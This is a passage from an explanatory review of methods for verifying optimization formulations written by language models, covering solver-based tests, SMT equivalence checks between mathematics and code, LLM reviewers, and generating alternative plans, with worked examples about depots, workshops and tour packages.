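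An example from Li and Hai shows how large an error tests can miss. A bakery chain has to decide which of three depots to operate and how to supply four stores, and the best plan costs $2,760 a week. Li and Hai deleted the constraint that allows one depot, Brook, to ship only if the chain operates it. The cost fell to $2,150, and none of the tests detected the error. The difference is exactly Brook's operating cost of $610, so the solver's plan supplied stores from Brook without including the cost of operating it.

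The guarantee of no false alarms also depends on labelling each number's role correctly. When a language model did the labelling, the tests flagged 155 formulations whose best values were right. Li and Hai reviewed all 155 and found that 119 were correct formulations with a wrong label. Skipping tests where the label conflicted with how the formulation used the number reduced these flags to 13, but the remaining tests caught fewer wrong formulations.

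Asking a language model whether a formulation is correct finds more errors than Li and Hai's tests. On a sample of 132 faulty and 60 correct formulations, a majority vote of five answers from DeepSeek-V4-flash caught 93% of the faulty ones and wrongly flagged 12% of the correct ones. Li and Hai's tests caught 48% and flagged none of the correct ones. The model's answers come without proof, and the wrong ones were stated as confidently as the right ones. Li and Hai suggest acting first on what their tests prove and treating the model's answers as advice. *VeriSimpl* (2026) combines the two approaches by using the solver to generate simpler questions about a formulation for a language model to answer.

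### Finding a plan that separates two versions

A language model often writes the mathematics as well as the code, and the two should describe the same problem. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ORSMT*, check this with an SMT solver (SMT is short for "satisfiability modulo theories"). An SMT solver takes a list of logical and arithmetic conditions and either finds values that meet all of them or proves that none exist. ORSMT uses it to look for:

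- a plan that the mathematics allows and the code forbids
- a plan that the code allows and the mathematics forbids
- two plans that the mathematics and the code rank differently

An SMT solver can compare a mathematical model with its code by searching for a plan on which the two give different results. If no such plan exists, the two versions are equivalent for the given data. If the mathematics limits labour and the code doesn't, the solver might return a plan to make 34 chairs, which needs only 68 units of wood but exceeds the labour limit at 102 hours. The comparison uses exact arithmetic and covers every plan, including those far from the optimum.

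In one benchmark problem, a manufacturer makes boats, planes, trains and trucks. The mathematical model required at least as many planes as boats, but the code reversed this constraint. The best plan was to make 89 trains and nothing else, which satisfies both versions, so the code returned the right value and ReLoop passed it. The SMT solver returned a plan to make one plane and nothing else, which the mathematical model allows but the code forbids.

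Zhang and colleagues tested 18,204 outputs, which six sizes of an older language model, Qwen2.5, had written for 3,034 problems. They proved that the mathematics and code matched in 7,867 outputs and didn't match in 1,905. In most of the rest, the mathematics or the code was missing or unusable. ORSMT can rebuild either one from the other, and it checks the result again before accepting it. Together with some revision by a language model, this raised the share of matching pairs from 43.2% to 88.2%. But the share of outputs that matched and had the right answer rose only from 25.2% to 40.2%, so more than half of the final matching pairs were still wrong.

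This can happen when both versions leave out the same requirement. If neither contains the labour limit, both allow the same plans, including making 60 chairs.

Another benchmark problem asked for the cheapest mix of four tour packages, subject to two capacity limits and two minimum quality standards. Both versions omitted the quality standards, and the mathematical version also omitted one capacity limit. Adding that limit made the versions match, but the cheapest plan was still to choose no packages, at a cost of zero. With the quality standards restored, the cheapest plan costs 16,300.

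### Checking against the description

ORSMT checks for such cases separately. It turns a requirement into a formula, linked to the sentence it came from, and looks for a plan that the formulation allows but the formula forbids. For the tour packages, the empty plan breaks the quality standards, which shows that both versions omit them.

In an audit of 654 pairs, ORSMT proved that 293 met every requirement it had a formula for. It found that 54 broke an explicit requirement and 75 broke only a symmetry condition. The results for the other 232 were inconclusive. The formulas are difficult to get. A benchmark's reference formulation can supply them, but a new problem doesn't come with a reference formulation.

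A language model can also check the formulation against the problem description. When Zhang and colleagues asked for one overall judgment, the model flagged only 20 of 1,452 formulations. When they told it to quote the sentence supporting each constraint, it flagged 71% of the formulations with wrong answers but also 43% of those with right ones. They adopted 231 of the resulting revisions, which raised the number of right answers in those 231 cases from 134 to 174.

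Acting on a reviewer's opinion can also replace correct answers with wrong ones. *Opt-Verifier* (2026) uses language models to review a formulation's structure and solution. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, it produced 2,139 new correct answers but lost 511 of the 4,931 that were already correct. ORSMT lost none, because it kept the original result whenever there was one.

None of these checks can find a requirement that the description leaves out, like Dantzig's limit on salt. *OptiLoop* (2026) may help a little. It gives the language model a library of standard constraints, such as warehouse capacity and inventory balance, and adds new ones after each success. The library could supply a constraint the user forgot to mention, provided an earlier problem had needed it.

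### When the best plan looks inferior

Each method so far relies on someone eventually writing the requirement down. *Some Simple-Minded Observations on the Role of Optimization in Public Systems Decision-Making* (1976) pointed out that public problems often have fuzzy constraints and vague goals, and that formal optimization hadn't gained wide acceptance for such problems. Planners responded partly by modelling several goals at once and considering only the *noninferior* plans, those that no other plan beats on one modelled goal without doing worse on another.

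E. Downey Brill argued in *The Use of Optimization Models in Public-Sector Planning* (1979) that this isn't enough. If the model omits something important, the best plan may be inferior within the model. For the workshop's owner who wanted to teach an apprentice, the best plan was 30 tables, no chairs and 40 hours of teaching. If the model covers only profit and leftover wood, that plan is inferior, because making 20 of each also leaves no wood and earns 1,000 instead of 900. A solver that gives profit any weight would never choose it.

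Brill concluded that planners should use models to generate alternatives and ideas instead of a single answer. *Modeling to Generate Alternatives* (1982) describes a technique called Hop, Skip and Jump, which looks for plans that meet a target on every modelled goal but are very different from those already found. On a land-use problem from a regional planning commission, it produced plans that did well on the modelled goals and had drastically different land-use patterns.

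A simple version works for the workshop. Suppose the owner will accept any profit of at least 900. The solver first maximizes profit, then minimizes the number of pieces, and then the number of tables.

| Solver's instruction | Tables | Chairs | Spare labour | Spare wood | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize profit | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Fewest pieces | 30 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 900 |
| Fewest tables | 14 | 24 | 0 | 16 | 900 |

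The second plan suits an owner who wants to teach apprentices, and the third suits one who promised a customer 24 chairs but forgot to include the order in the model. The model covers neither concern. With a profit target of 950, no plan with 24 chairs would qualify.

Someone then has to choose between the plans without a stated criterion. If the owner can explain why the third plan is better, that explanation belongs in the model. If not, the choice may be a whim or may serve the chooser's interests. Such a choice would be hard to challenge because every plan on the list met the model's targets.

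The method is still useful because people often can't state a requirement until they see a plan that meets or breaks it. An owner who sees 24 chairs in the third plan may remember the promise, add it as a constraint and solve again. Seeing alternatives therefore lets people use the solve-and-repair cycle to keep good features they forgot to ask for. The target also limits the modelled profit lost through a poor choice, here to 100. Brown and Rosenthal likewise use constraints to make plans differ, and leave the judgment to the client.

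This defence is weaker when the people who choose a solution aren't the ones harmed by what the model omits. Members of a planning commission who compare several maps will probably notice what matters to them, but may miss what matters to residents who aren't present.

Alternatives are also more useful for finding a missing goal than a missing limit. Suppose the workshop's model has no labour limit, and the owner accepts any plan within 10% of the best reported profit of 1,200. Every alternative earns at least 1,080 on paper, but the workshop can't earn more than 1,000 in practice, so all of them are impossible, however different they look.

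*Generating Robust Portfolios of Optimization Models using Large Language Models* (2026) uses language models to write several formulations of the same problem, because no single one is sure to be reliable. If one formulation has a labour limit and another doesn't, their plans will probably differ, and someone can find out why. The method is less useful when the formulations share a mistake, because their plans can agree and still be wrong.
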